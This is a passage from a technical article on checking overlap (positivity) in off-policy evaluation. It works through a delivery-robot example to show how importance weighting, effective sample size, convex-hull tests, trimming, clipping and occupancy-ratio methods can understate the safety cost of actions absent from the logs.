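The threshold is a matter of judgment. Oberst, Johansson and colleagues (2019), in *Characterization of Overlap in Observational Studies*, mention 0.1 as a rule of thumb. Wolf, Shabat and Shteingart (2021), in *Positivity Validation Detection and Explainability via Zero Fraction Multi-Hypothesis Testing*, use a significance test instead. They sort the estimated propensities into 100 bins, look for bins that contain cases of one action and none of the other, and correct for the number of bins tested. When they deleted one segment of customers from the group that received a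 company's email campaign, the method found the gap. Wolf and colleagues want to detect gaps that result from a rule and ignore those due to chance, but their test can't fully separate the two because it only checks whether an action is rarer in one bin than elsewhere. A controller that drove fast on 1 percent of crowded streets could leave the same empty bin as one that never did.

A classifier will also output a propensity for a context that never occurred. If the log contains no flooded streets, the model may still estimate the probability of driving fast on one at 0.5, well above zero. Oberst and colleagues demonstrate this problem using measurements of two species of iris. A method based on propensities alone placed several flowers of a third species in the region of overlap, although the data contained none of that species. They therefore also require the context to lie where the log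 has data.

### What the weights add up to

With propensities, an analyst can also estimate the target policy's cost directly from the log. Importance weighting multiplies each logged cost $c_i$ by

$$w_i=\frac{\pi(a_i\mid s_i)}{\pi_b(a_i\mid s_i)},$$

so that actions the target policy favors count for more. There are two common ways to average the results over $n$ cases:

$$\hat C_{\text{unnormalized}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i c_i,\qquad \hat C_{\text{normalized}}=\frac{\sum_i w_i c_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

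"Always fast" never drives slowly, so the 600 slow crossings have a weight of 0. Each of the 400 fast crossings of clear streets has a weight of $1/0.5=2$. Those crossings had 8 incidents, so the weighted total is 16. The unnormalized estimate is $16/1000=0.016$ and the normalized one is $16/800=0.02$. Both estimates are under the budget of 0.05, but the true cost is 0.136.

To see where the missing cost went, write out the expected value of the unnormalized estimate:

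$$\mathbb{E}[wc]=\sum_s p(s)\sum_{a:\,\pi_b(a\mid s)>0}\pi_b(a\mid s)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_b(a\mid s)}\,c(s,a)=\sum_s p(s)\sum_{a:\,\pi_b(a\mid s)>0}\pi(a\mid s)\,c(s,a).$$

The old probabilities cancel, but the sum includes only actions that the behavior policy can take. Leaving out the others amounts to giving them a cost of zero, so the unnormalized estimate is $0.8\times0.02+0.2\times0=0.016$. The normalized estimate gives the missing crossings the average cost of the rest, 0.02. Zero is the most favorable value a cost can have, but it is a cautious value for rewards that are never negative. For example, the unnormalized estimate of the reward for "always fast" is 1.6, below the true value of 2.

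The usual 95 percent confidence interval around 0.016 runs from about 0.005 to 0.027. It also doesn't show whether the policy takes actions missing from the log, because it measures only the variation among logged crossings.

The mean weight does show when a policy takes actions the log lacks. Setting every cost to 1 in the formula above gives the expected weight, which is the share of the target policy's behavior that lies inside the support. With full overlap, this share is 1. The robot's weights add up to 800 over 1,000 crossings, a mean of 0.8, so the log has no counterpart for 20 percent of what "always fast" would do. *Positivity Sized-Up Effectively* (Hofstede, 2026) reports that the most common check for positivity is a version of this one, which tests whether the mean of rescaled weights is close to 1.

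The popular doubly robust estimate, which corrects a model's predictions with weighted errors from the log, doesn't solve the problem. Tamano explains in *DOLCE* (2025) that its bias depends on the model's error for unsupported actions. The robot's additive model has no average error on fast clear crossings, so the correction is zero and the doubly robust estimate is the same as the model's, 0.028. Tamano also notes that unsupported actions are common because logging systems often enforce eligibility rules or safety constraints. If an action is missing from a log because someone thought it was dangerous, zero is an especially poor guess at its safety cost.

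A low mean weight doesn't prove that an action was impossible, since a rare action can be missing by chance. The mean can also be low because the propensity model is wrong, as *Impact of Near‐Positivity Violations on IPTW‐Estimated Marginal Structural Survival Models* (2025) points out. A mean of 1 doesn't prove overlap either. Suppose the log didn't record crowding. The propensity of driving fast would then be 0.4 on every street, each fast crossing would have a weight of 2.5, and the mean would be 1. The estimated cost would be 0.02, and no test on the recorded variables could detect the lack of overlap.

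### Effective sample size

A few very large weights make an estimate depend on a few logged cases. The effective sample size measures this:

$$\mathrm{ESS}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

If $m$ cases have equal weight and the rest have zero weight, the formula gives $m$. For "always fast" it gives $800^2/(400\times2^2)=400$, which looks adequate. But the formula uses only the weights of logged cases, so crossings that never happened don't affect the result.

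Now suppose that 2 of the 200 crowded crossings had been fast. The propensity of driving fast on a crowded street is then 0.01, and those two crossings have a weight of 100 each. The weights add up to $800+200=1000$, so the mean is 1 and the log supports everything the target policy does. But the effective sample size drops to

$$\frac{1000^2}{400\times2^2+2\times100^2}=\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{21{,}600}\approx46.$$

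The log is better now that it has some evidence about the dangerous action, but its effective sample size has fallen by almost 90 percent. An analyst who ranked the two logs by this measure would choose the one with no such evidence.

| Log used to evaluate "always fast" | Mean weight | ESS | Unnormalized cost | Normalized cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 400 | 0.016 | 0.020 |
| Original, crowding not recorded | 1.0 | 400 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
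| Two fast crowded crossings, one incident | 1.0 | 46 | 0.116 | 0.116 |

The two crossings are still little evidence to base a decision on. At the true incident rate of 0.60, both end safely 16 percent of the time, and when they do, the estimate is again 0.016.

Hofstede traces the effective sample size to Leslie Kish's work on survey design in the 1960s and argues that the usual formula is poorly suited to causal questions, partly because it assumes that outcomes vary equally in all cases. Fast crowded crossings violate this assumption because their outcomes are much less predictable than those of other crossings. Hofstede proposes a "targeted" version that multiplies the sample size by the estimated variance of the outcome under the target policy, divided by the variance of the weighted outcome in the log.

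For the robot's unnormalized estimate, with one incident in the two fast crowded crossings, the targeted effective sample size is about 10 instead of 46. That is more realistic, but it depends on the incident. If both crossings had ended safely, their large weights would multiply costs of zero, and the targeted effective sample size would be 496. When costs are rare, this measure can be highest for logs that happen to contain none.

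Hofstede also shows that the targeted version can't detect a complete lack of overlap. If treated and untreated people have no characteristics in common, everyone's propensity for the treatment they received is 1, so all unnormalized weights are 1 and the effective sample size equals the full sample size. In simulations with 500 people and five characteristics, the effective sample size fell as the two groups moved apart, but for the unnormalized estimate it then rose back to the full sample size. Hofstede calls this a minor weakness because such severe violations are obvious from the propensities. The robot's gap is less obvious because it affects only one kind of street, and the weights on the other kind look normal.

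The two measures are best used together because the mean weight estimates how much of the target policy's behavior the log covers, and the effective sample size indicates how precisely one can estimate the cost of the covered part from the log.

### Distance from the logged cases

King and Zeng (2006), in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, offer a test that needs no propensities. It asks whether a proposed case lies inside the convex hull of the logged ones, the smallest convex region that contains them all. In two dimensions, the hull is the shape of a rubber band stretched around the data points. A case $x$ is inside if it is a weighted average of logged cases:

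$$x=\sum_i\lambda_i x_i,\qquad \lambda_i\ge0,\qquad \sum_i\lambda_i=1.$$

Constructing the hull is impractical with many variables, so King and Zeng instead use linear programming to check whether suitable values of $\lambda_i$ exist.

We can write each crossing as a pair (crowded, fast) with entries of 0 or 1. The log contains (0,0), (0,1) and (1,0), and their convex hull is a triangle. A weighted average of these points has a first entry of 1 only if all the weight is on (1,0), which makes its second entry 0. The point (1,1) is therefore outside the hull, and the test correctly flags the fast crowded crossing.

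The reason to care about distance is that models which agree on the data can disagree away from it. If two models $g_1$ and $g_2$ make about the same prediction at a point $x^*$ in the middle of the data, and their slopes never exceed $L_1$ and $L_2$, then

$$|g_1(x)-g_2(x)|\le(L_1+L_2)\,\|x-x^*\|,$$

apart from their small difference at $x^*$. The possible disagreement grows with the distance from the data, whichever models the analyst happened to try.

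King and Zeng applied the test to the question of what would happen if every autocracy became a full democracy and every full democracy an autocracy. In a widely used dataset of 5,814 country-years, only 28.4 percent of the switched cases were inside the hull. An autocratic Poland in 1990 was inside because the data included autocracies that otherwise resembled it, but an autocratic Canada in 1996 was outside.

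The hull can contain large regions with no data. Suppose the log also had fast crossings of streets packed for a parade, with the crowd behind barriers. On a scale of crowding from 0 to 1, the log would then have fast crossings at 0 and 1, and an ordinary crowded street at 0.5 would lie between them. A fast crossing of that street would pass the test, although the log has none like it and the risk may be much higher than at 0 or 1. King and Zeng therefore add a measure of distance. They divide the difference between two cases on each variable by that variable's range, then average the results over the variables. By this measure, the nearest crossings in the original log are at a distance of 0.5 from a fast crossing of a crowded street.

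The hull test can also be too strict, since a model with the right form may extrapolate well. King and Zeng concede this to their critics in *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals* (2009), but reply that the necessary assumptions can't be tested with observational data. The robot's estimate of 0.06 for a fast crowded crossing came from such an assumption.

### Simulating the error

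The parametric bootstrap estimates how much bias a lack of overlap causes in a given estimate. Wang, Petersen and colleagues developed it for importance weighting in *Diagnosing Bias in the Inverse Probability of Treatment Weighted Estimator*, and Petersen, Porter and colleagues (2010) present it in *Diagnosing and Responding to Violations in the Positivity Assumption* as a tool for judging how serious a lack of overlap is. The analyst fits models of the logged actions and outcomes and treats them as a simulated world in which the true value is known. The analyst then generates many new logs from this world, applies the estimator to each, and compares the average result with the true value.

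In the robot's simulated world, the old controller never drives fast on crowded streets, and the additive model sets the incident rate for doing so at 0.06. This makes the correct value for "always fast" 0.028 in the simulation. The unnormalized estimate averages 0.016 across the simulated logs, so the bootstrap estimate of the bias is $-0.012$. That is a useful warning, but the real bias is $0.016-0.136=-0.12$, ten times as large. The bootstrap underestimates the bias because the simulation uses the additive model's guess for fast driving on crowded streets, where the logs have no data.

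If the analyst instead tests the additive model's own estimate, the bootstrap bias is zero. The model generated the simulated outcomes, so refitting it to them returns its original estimate of 0.028 on average. A small bootstrap bias is therefore no reason to trust an estimate, although a large one is a reason to distrust it.

The simulation must also draw new actions. In *Plasmode simulation*, Shaw (2025) warns about a popular shortcut that copies each person's recorded action along with their characteristics. Each person then takes that action with probability one, so the simulated data violate positivity even if the original data did not.

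### Describing the region of overlap

Engineers who have found a gap need to know which situations it covers. Oberst and colleagues developed an algorithm, OverRule, that describes the region of overlap in short logical rules. For a target policy $\pi$, the region consists of contexts that resemble the logged ones and also belong to

$$\mathcal{B}^{\epsilon}(\pi)=\{s:\ \pi_b(a\mid s)>\epsilon\ \text{ for every } a \text{ with } \pi(a\mid s)>0\}.$$

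OverRule first fits a compact set of rules that covers nearly all logged contexts and as little of the remaining space as possible. It then estimates propensities, labels each logged context as inside or outside $\mathcal{B}^{\epsilon}(\pi)$, and fits a second set of rules to the labels. For "always fast", the result would be a single rule, "the street is clear".

Oberst and colleagues tested OverRule on data that combined a randomized trial of job training with people from outside the trial. They used trial membership as the correct answer because all the trained people came from the trial. They compared OverRule with a method from *Discrete Optimization for Interpretable Study Populations and Randomization Inference* (2014), which looks for the largest box (a range for each variable) that contains only people with acceptable propensities. With the same propensity model, OverRule's balanced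 accuracy, the average of its accuracies inside and outside the region, was 88 percent, compared with 80 percent for the box.

OverRule wrongly included 15 percent of the people outside the region, compared with 4 percent for the box. But the box wrongly excluded 35 percent of the people inside the region, compared with 9 percent for OverRule. A designer whose main safety concern is allowing unsupported actions, rather than ruling out supported ones, might prefer the box despite its lower overall accuracy.

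Readable rules also let experts look for mistakes. Oberst and colleagues used rules to describe which surgical patients might receive either a high or a low dose of opioids, and these rules covered 27 percent of patients. Two surgeons and a medical student found most of the rules easy to interpret, but one combination of procedures puzzled them until they realized that hospitals billed catheters as urinary surgery. The researchers also ran their algorithm on records of 65,000 patients with urinary tract infections, for a policy that follows antibiotic guidelines. An infectious disease specialist confirmed that the resulting rules mainly picked out the uncomplicated cases to which doctors apply the guidelines.

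### What the usual remedies change

Once a test finds a gap, an analyst can change the population, the weights or the policy. Petersen and colleagues point out that all such changes replace the original question with a somewhat different one that the data can answer.

**Trimming** removes cases with extreme propensities. Oberst and colleagues describe how Crump and colleagues (2009) choose the cutoff that gives the most precise estimate for the remaining population. For "always fast", trimming removes the crowded streets, and the estimated cost is 0.02. This is the correct cost of driving fast on clear streets, but crowded streets contribute $0.2\times0.60=0.12$ of the policy's true cost of 0.136, so trimming has removed 88 percent of the harm from the evaluation.

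This is likely to happen whenever the old decision-makers avoided an action because it was dangerous. It happened in the sepsis study for which the box method was developed, which compared intensive care with an ordinary hospital ward for 1,507 patients. Many intensive-care patients were sicker than anyone on the ward, so the data could not show what would have happened to them there. Restricting the analysis to comparable patients lowered the intensive-care group's average blood lactate, a marker of severity, from 4.26 to 3.22. The study found no evidence of a difference in mortality among the less severely ill patients, but that result can't justify sending the sickest ones to a ward.

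Trimming is safe if the designer restricts the policy in the same way. The robot could drive fast where the overlap rule holds and keep the old controller's behavior elsewhere. The log supports the cost estimate of 0.026 for that policy, but the robot would have to recognize crowded streets reliably in operation.

**Clipping** caps the weights. In the log with two fast crowded crossings, a cap of 10 reduces their weights from 100 to 10 and raises the effective sample size from 46 to about 374. Even if both crossings had ended in incidents, the unnormalized estimate would be only $(16+20)/1000=0.036$, within the budget, because clipping reduces the weight of the log's only evidence of danger. On average, the clipped estimate describes a policy that drives fast in 10 percent of crowded crossings and has no cost in the other 90 percent. The mean weight, now 0.82, still shows how much behavior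 is missing, so it is worth calculating both before and after clipping.

Mild clipping can be a reasonable compromise when overlap is nearly adequate. *Impact of Near‐Positivity Violations* reports simulations in which limiting weights at the 1st and 99th percentiles could make estimates much more stable, but tighter limits usually worsened the bias. Clipping can only lower an unnormalized estimate of a non-negative cost, so its bias always makes a policy look safer.

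Tamano instead calculates the weights from an earlier context, where overlap may still hold. For the robot, this could be the previous street. If crowding on one street does not predict crowding on the next, the old controller drove fast 40 percent of the time after any previous street, so every fast crossing has a weight of 2.5. The method combines these weights with a cost model and is unbiased if the model's error does not depend on the current context for a given earlier context and action. The additive model fails this condition because its error is 0 for fast clear crossings and $-0.54$ for fast crowded ones, so the estimate remains 0.028.

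**Incremental policies** avoid the gap by changing the old probabilities only in proportion. Zhao, Chambaz and colleagues (2023), in *Positivity-free Policy Learning with Observational Data*, build on work by Edward Kennedy and multiply the odds of an action by a factor $\delta$, which may differ from one context to another. If the old probability of the action was $\pi_b(s)$, the new one is

$$\pi_\delta(s)=\frac{\delta\,\pi_b(s)}{\delta\,\pi_b(s)+1-\pi_b(s)}.$$

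An action with an old probability of zero keeps that probability, whatever the value of $\delta$. When $\delta$ is at least 1, no weight can exceed $\delta$. With $\delta=9$, the robot would drive fast on 90 percent of clear streets and never on crowded ones, for a safety cost of $0.8\times(0.9\times0.02+0.1\times0.01)+0.2\times0.05=0.0252$. This estimate applies to making the old controller more inclined to drive fast, not to making the robot always drive fast.

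The guarantee depends on the old probabilities being right. If a smooth model estimates the old controller's chance of driving fast on a crowded street at 0.02 when it is really zero, the same formula raises it to about 0.16. The new policy would then drive fast in roughly one crowded crossing in six, even though the logs contain no example of the result. Where the old controller's code forbids an action, the designer should set its old probability to zero instead of using the fitted model's estimate.

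## Do these tests still work with many variables and long sequences?

The robot's log has one variable describing the street and one decision per episode. A real delivery robot may record hundreds of sensor readings and cross dozens of streets in a run. More readings and longer runs both make overlap less likely and harder to check.

### Many small differences

D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, prove that strict overlap limits how much the contexts of two actions can differ on average. Suppose half the logged crossings were fast, and rescale each of $p$ recorded variables to have a standard deviation of 1 within the fast group and within the slow group. If the propensity of driving fast always lies between $\eta$ and $1-\eta$, then

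$$\frac1p\sum_{k=1}^{p}\big|\mu_{\text{fast},k}-\mu_{\text{slow},k}\big|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{\lambda}{p}\left(\frac{1}{\eta(1-\eta)}-4\right)},$$

where $\mu_{\text{fast},k}$ and $\mu_{\text{slow},k}$ are the averages of variable $k$ in the two groups. The number $\lambda$ is the largest eigenvalue of the variables' covariance matrix (the smaller of the two groups' values), and it measures how strongly the variables move together. It equals 1 if they are uncorrelated, so the permitted difference shrinks like $1/\sqrt p$. If every pair has a correlation of 0.5, $\lambda$ is $(p+1)/2$ and the permitted difference levels off. With many variables, strict overlap therefore requires either strong correlation or nearly equal averages.

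By Bayes' theorem, strict overlap limits how much more common any context can be in one group than in the other. For $\eta=0.1$ and equally sized groups, the limit is a factor of 9, however many variables the log contains. Each variable that gives new information about the old decision counts toward that limit.

Suppose the robot has many yes-or-no sensor readings. Each is "yes" in 55 percent of fast crossings and 45 percent of slow ones, and the readings are independent of each other given the speed. The average of each reading then differs by 0.20 standard deviations between fast and slow crossings, which looks harmless for a single reading.

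| Readings | Permitted average difference for $\eta=0.1$ | Best accuracy at guessing the old speed | Crossings with propensity between 0.1 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.67 | 55% | 100% |
| 10 | 0.84 | 62% | 100% |
| 100 | 0.27 | 84% | 52% |
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 99.9% | 0.2% |

With 1,000 readings, the actual difference of 0.20 is well above the permitted 0.08, so strict overlap must fail. The propensity for driving fast is below 0.1 in almost every slow crossing, and "always fast" has little support in half the log. With 100 readings, the difference is within the limit, but almost half the crossings still have extreme propensities. Meeting the limit doesn't establish overlap, because the theorem gives only a necessary condition.

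Trimming becomes impractical too, because the share of cases with propensities between $\eta$ and $1-\eta$ can't exceed the best classifier's error rate divided by $\eta$. Regularization, which simplifies a model by shrinking its coefficients, doesn't help either, because it can make the estimated propensities less extreme but the limits apply to the true ones.

The theorem matters less if the old decisions depended on only a few variables. If the robot's controller set the speed at random, with probabilities that depended only on crowding, then overlap in crowding guarantees overlap in all 1,000 readings. Engineers can check the controller's code to see whether it used only crowding. The problem is harder if a human operator responded to hundreds of cues, because leaving some of them out of the analysis to restore overlap may omit a common cause of speed and incidents.

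### Guessing the old decision

The accuracy column in the table can be used to test strict overlap. In a context where the propensity of driving fast is $e$, the best guess of the old speed is right with probability $\max(e,1-e)$. Under strict overlap, this probability is at most $1-\eta$ in every context, so no classifier can be more accurate than that overall. For example, if a classifier guesses the old speed correctly 84 percent of the time, $\eta$ can be at most 0.16.

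*Distribution-Free Assessment of Population Overlap in Observational Studies* (Lei, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) turns this into a formal test. An analyst trains any classifier on one part of the log, measures its accuracy on the rest, and allows for sampling error. With 10,000 held-out crossings, the allowance is about 0.04 at 95 percent confidence, so an accuracy of 84 percent shows that $\eta$ is at most about 0.20. A poor classifier gives a weaker limit, but the limit is still valid.

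A small limit on $\eta$ is strong evidence of poor overlap, but a large one isn't evidence of good overlap. In the robot's original log, any guess is right half the time on clear streets, and "slow" is always right on crowded streets. Always guessing "slow" therefore gives the best possible accuracy, $0.8\times0.5+0.2\times1=60$ percent. This shows only that $\eta$ is at most 0.4, when its true value is 0.

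Lei and colleagues also propose tests that are more sensitive to such gaps. One compares how often each group has extreme propensity estimates. A third of the robot's slow crossings were on crowded streets, but none of its fast ones were. With 500 held-out crossings, the simplest version of this test lowers the limit to about 0.22, and more data would bring it closer to 0. No test can rule out a gap in contexts that almost never appear in the log.

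On real data, the tests can distinguish a randomized comparison from a poor one. Lei and colleagues compared 185 participants in a job-training program with 15,992 people from a national survey on eight characteristics. The test of extremes implied that this comparison was at least 77 percent less statistically efficient than a randomized experiment with groups of the same sizes. The test detected no loss of efficiency when they used the program's own randomized control group instead.

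### Weights over long runs

To evaluate a whole run by importance weighting, an analyst multiplies the weights of its steps:

$$W=\prod_{t=1}^{H}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)},$$

where $H$ is the number of steps. Suppose the old controller drove fast on half of all clear streets and the target policy would do so on 60 percent. Each fast crossing then has a weight of $0.6/0.5=1.2$ and each slow one $0.4/0.5=0.8$. The average of $W$ is 1 for any length of run, but the average of its square is $\big(\tfrac12\times1.2^2+\tfrac12\times0.8^2\big)^H=1.04^H$.

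| Crossings per run | Average squared weight | Median weight | Expected effective sample size of 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.48 | 0.82 | 676 |
| 100 | 50.5 | 0.13 | 20 |
| 200 | 2,551 | 0.017 | 0.4 |

At 200 crossings, most runs have weights near zero, and the average weight of 1 depends on rare, heavily weighted runs that a log of 1,000 runs will usually lack. Because costs are never negative, the unnormalized cost estimate will then usually be too low, even though the target policy takes only logged actions and differs only slightly from the old controller at each step.

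Researchers call this growth the curse of horizon. It can go unnoticed because analysts estimate the spread of the weights from the same runs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a simulation with 100,000 episodes in which the estimated variance was lower at 64 steps than at 32, which is impossible for the true variance. The runs that account for most of the true variance were too rare to appear in the simulation. An effective sample size calculated from a log can likewise be far too high, and it can never fall below 1.

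### Ratios of occupancy

If the next state and the cost depend only on the present state and action, the path that led there doesn't matter. An analyst can then replace the product with a single ratio of occupancies,

$$\omega(s,a)=\frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{d^{\pi_b}(s,a)},\qquad C(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^{\pi_b}}\big[\omega(s,a)\,c(s,a)\big].$$

In the example above, speed has no effect on which street comes next, so both policies visit the same states equally often. The ratio is 1.2 for a fast crossing and 0.8 for a slow one, whether the run has ten crossings or a thousand.

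*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) gives a similar example with an odd number of states arranged in a circle. One policy usually moves clockwise and the other counterclockwise, with the probabilities reversed. The variance of the product of weights grows exponentially with run length, but in the long run both policies visit every state equally often, so the ratio of state frequencies is exactly 1.

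Occupancy ratios don't help if the target policy visits states that are rare in the log. In the earlier example of the robot whose brakes heat up, the old controller made ten fast crossings in a row in only one run in 1,024. The ratio for "always fast" at the tenth crossing is therefore 1,024 if the state includes brake temperature, but only 2 if it doesn't. Without temperature, the estimate looks precise, but it assigns crossings with hot brakes the average incident rate of all logged fast crossings, most of which had cooler brakes.

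In *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019) found that ratios of long-run state frequencies do not always have lower variance than products of weights when the number of steps is finite. They give conditions under which the ratios do have lower variance, including conditions under which the gap becomes exponential in long runs.

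### When the ratio has no ceiling

Many guarantees for occupancy ratios assume a ceiling on $\omega$, which fails in the queue example from the first section. Mehrabi and Wager replace the ceiling with a condition they call weak distributional overlap. For the ratio $\omega(s)$ of state frequencies, it requires

$$\Pr\nolimits_{\pi_b}\big(\omega(s)\ge y\big)\le\frac{C}{y^{1+\delta}}$$

for every $y>0$, with some constants $C$ and $\delta>0$. Large ratios can occur, but they have to be rare in the log, and a larger $\delta$ means they are rarer. The ratio of action probabilities must still have a ceiling, so the condition doesn't cover an action that the old controller never took.

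Their estimator combines a critic with weighted corrections from the log, and caps the state ratio at a level that rises as the log grows. If the ratio and the critic are estimated well enough, the mean squared error after $T$ logged steps falls at the following rates:

| Tail of the state ratio | Mean squared error | Data needed to halve the typical error |
|---|---|---|
| $\delta>1$ | $1/T$ | 4 times as much |
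| $\delta=1$ | $(\log T)/T$ | slightly over 4 times |
| $\delta<1$ | $T^{-2\delta/(1+\delta)}$ | $2^{(1+\delta)/\delta}$ times |

When $\delta$ exceeds 1, the error shrinks with more data at the same rate as it would with a ceiling. In the queue, $1+\delta=\log(1/\rho_b)/\log(\rho/\rho_b)$, where $\rho_b$ and $\rho$ are the arrival rates under the old and new policies, divided by the service rate. If $\rho_b$ is 0.5 and $\rho$ is 0.6, $\delta$ is 2.8 and the rate is the same as with a ceiling. If $\rho$ is 0.8 instead, $\delta$ is 0.47 and halving the error takes almost nine times as much data.

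Systems are harder to evaluate when the effects of past states fade slowly. Suppose the difference between any two starting distributions shrinks by a factor of $e^{1/t_0}$ at each step, and no action's weight exceeds $e^{\zeta}$. Mehrabi and Wager prove that weak overlap then holds with $\delta=1/(\zeta t_0)$. If the largest weight is 2, halving the error takes about five times as much data when $t_0$ is 2 steps, and about 240 times as much when $t_0$ is 10. No estimator can achieve a better rate for every system of this kind, although many individual systems are easier.

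In simulations with queues, capping the ratio made estimates much more accurate. However, these tests used the exact ratio, which an analyst with only a log would have to estimate. Like clipping, the cap reduces the influence of states that appear rarely in the log but that the new policy visits more often. If the critic underestimates the cost of those states, the logged data will correct only part of the error.

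### Estimating the ratio from a log

van der Laan and Kallus (2026), in *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness*, estimate the ratio in repeated rounds. Their algorithm, FORE, starts with a ratio of 1 everywhere. In each round it weights the logged steps by the current ratio, draws the target policy's action in each logged next state, and mixes the resulting pairs with the target policy's starting pairs. It then fits a new ratio that makes the log resemble this mixture. Without estimation error, each round reduces the distance from the true ratio, measured by KL divergence, by at least the discount factor.

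The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The log's support must include the target policy's starting pairs and every pair it could reach one step after a logged pair.
- The family of models must contain a close approximation of the true ratio.
- Its estimated ratios must stay within fixed limits, and the true ratio must be positive wherever the log has data and seldom very close to zero.

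Earlier methods needed more than a model that can represent the true values exactly. Even with such a model, a critic can become unstable during training, because training weights its errors by how often the old policy visited each state. In a simulated problem with 10,000 logged transitions, a standard critic's typical error was about 41,800. Reweighting its training with FORE's ratio reduced the error to 0.052, while a competing method reached 0.025. Van der Laan and Kallus caution that estimating the ratio may be at least as hard as estimating the critic when overlap is weak, there are many variables or the target policy is nearly deterministic.

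"Always fast" violates the coverage assumption at the first crowded street. For such cases van der Laan and Kallus offer a version that stops counting a run when it reaches an uncovered pair, and reports how much discounted occupancy came before that point. Suppose each street is crowded with probability 0.2, independently of the others, and the discount factor is 0.9. The covered share is then

$$1-\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}0.9^t\times0.8^t\times0.2=1-\frac{0.2}{1-0.72}\approx0.29.$$

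Only 20 percent of the crossings lack support, but 71 percent of the discounted occupancy comes at or after the first unsupported crossing. The stopped total counts all harm from that point on as zero, so it underestimates the safety cost, as the unnormalized estimate does.

In simulations with missing support and 10,000 transitions, the stopped ratio had a median error of 0.032, compared with 1.154 for the standard version. The comparison favors the stopped version because the standard one estimates a different quantity, but it still shows that the algorithm can learn where to stop.

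### Overlap in a summary

Overlap may not be necessary in every recorded variable. D'Amour and colleagues describe a result by Hansen (2008) that if the outcome of each action depends on the context only through some summary $r(s)$, overlap in that summary is enough. This requirement is never stricter than overlap in the full record, and it can be much weaker. Suppose the old controller always drove slowly when the battery was low, and battery level has no effect on incidents. Leaving out battery level restores overlap without biasing the cost estimate. Adjusting for a variable like this, which predicts the action but not the outcome, can also amplify the bias from hidden causes.

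Such a summary is hard to find. It has to contain everything that affects the cost of the target policy's actions, including actions that are not in the log, and a model trained on logged costs has no examples of those actions.

Suppose the robot's 1,000 crossings were all on uncrowded streets, and 200 of them were at blind corners, where the old controller always drove slowly. Slow crossings have an incident rate of 0.01 with or without a blind corner. Fast crossings have a rate of 0.02 on open streets and 0.60 at blind corners. Blind corners make no difference to cost anywhere in the log, so a model that keeps only the information that helps it predict cost will discard whether a corner is blind.

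Without the corners, the log gives the same results as the earlier log did when crowding was left out. The mean weight is 1, and the estimated cost of "always fast" is 0.02 when the true cost is 0.136. The full record would have failed the overlap test, but the summary passes because it leaves out the variable that shows the gap.

A blind corner and a low battery are indistinguishable in the log because both predict the old speed perfectly and neither predicts the logged cost. Telling them apart takes outside knowledge, such as why the controller's designers made it slow down. The overlap tests are therefore worth running on the full record as well as on the summary, and it is worth asking for such a reason whenever a discarded variable accounts for the difference in results. *ODD* (2025), which uses a classifier to measure overlap between two datasets, also warns that the result depends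 on the classifier's input representation and training.

Outside knowledge can also justify a weaker overlap requirement. In *Evaluation of Active Feature Acquisition Methods for Time-varying Feature Settings*, von Kleist, Zamanian and colleagues (2023) study systems that decide which medical tests to order. The researchers assume that performing a test doesn't change the condition it measures. This lets them reuse recorded results for a different sequence of tests and greatly reduces the overlap they need. The assumption is reasonable for a blood test but doubtful for an invasive heart examination that can cause bleeding.

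The robot's designers might similarly know that its speed doesn't affect which streets come next. They could then continue the evaluation past each fast crowded crossing, which would raise the covered share from 29 percent to 80 percent. The safety cost of those crossings would still be unknown.

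## What can be concluded about cost where there is no data?

An analyst can't learn from the robot's logs how dangerous it is to drive fast on a crowded street, but can still calculate a range for the missing cost. The width of that range depends on the analyst's assumptions.

### Different worlds, identical logs

Two hypothetical worlds differ only in the incident rate of a fast crowded crossing. The rate is 0.06 in the mild world, as the additive model predicts, and 0.60 in the harsh world. "Always fast" has a cost of 0.028 per crossing in the mild world, which is within the budget of 0.05, and 0.136 in the harsh world.

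The probability of a particular log of $n$ crossings is

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(s_i)\,\pi_b(a_i\mid s_i)\,P(c_i\mid s_i,a_i).$$

The streets, the old controller and the incident rates for every state-action pair that controller can produce are the same in both worlds. The worlds differ only in the incident rate for a pair with $\pi_b(a\mid s)=0$, and any log containing that pair has probability zero. Each possible log therefore has the same probability in both worlds.

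If a procedure that uses only the log correctly approves "always fast" 95 percent of the time in the mild world, it also approves it 95 percent of the time in the harsh world, where the policy is far over budget. If a procedure instead estimates the policy's cost from the log, its average estimate must be off by at least 0.054 in one of the worlds, which is half the distance between 0.028 and 0.136. These limits apply to neural networks, ensembles, cross-validation and any other method that uses only the log. In tasks with many steps, the two worlds can also differ in where the unlogged action leads.

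Gaps like this are common in logs because institutions often follow fixed rules. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) studies a risk assessment that helps judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, decide whether to release people before trial. Its scores follow published formulas based on nine risk factors, so no case could have received a different recommendation. Many models of what would happen under other recommendations fit such data equally well.

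The argument doesn't rule out estimating the cost of a policy that stays inside the support, or detecting that a policy leaves it. It applies only to actions with zero probability under the logging policy, not to rare ones.

Engineers can collect data on the missing action, restrict the policy to the support, as Zhao and colleagues do by leaving zero probabilities at zero, or make an assumption that rules out one of the worlds. Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, sort such assumptions into three groups. Parametric assumptions fix the form of a function everywhere, functional constraints limit a property such as its slope, and mechanistic assumptions draw on knowledge of the underlying process. Some learning methods rely on such an assumption implicitly. Tree ensembles, for example, extend a function beyond the data as a constant.

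### Bounds from the range of the cost

Partial identification means deriving a range for a quantity when the data and assumptions don't fix a single value. To apply it here, split the target policy's expected cost by whether the old controller could have taken the action:

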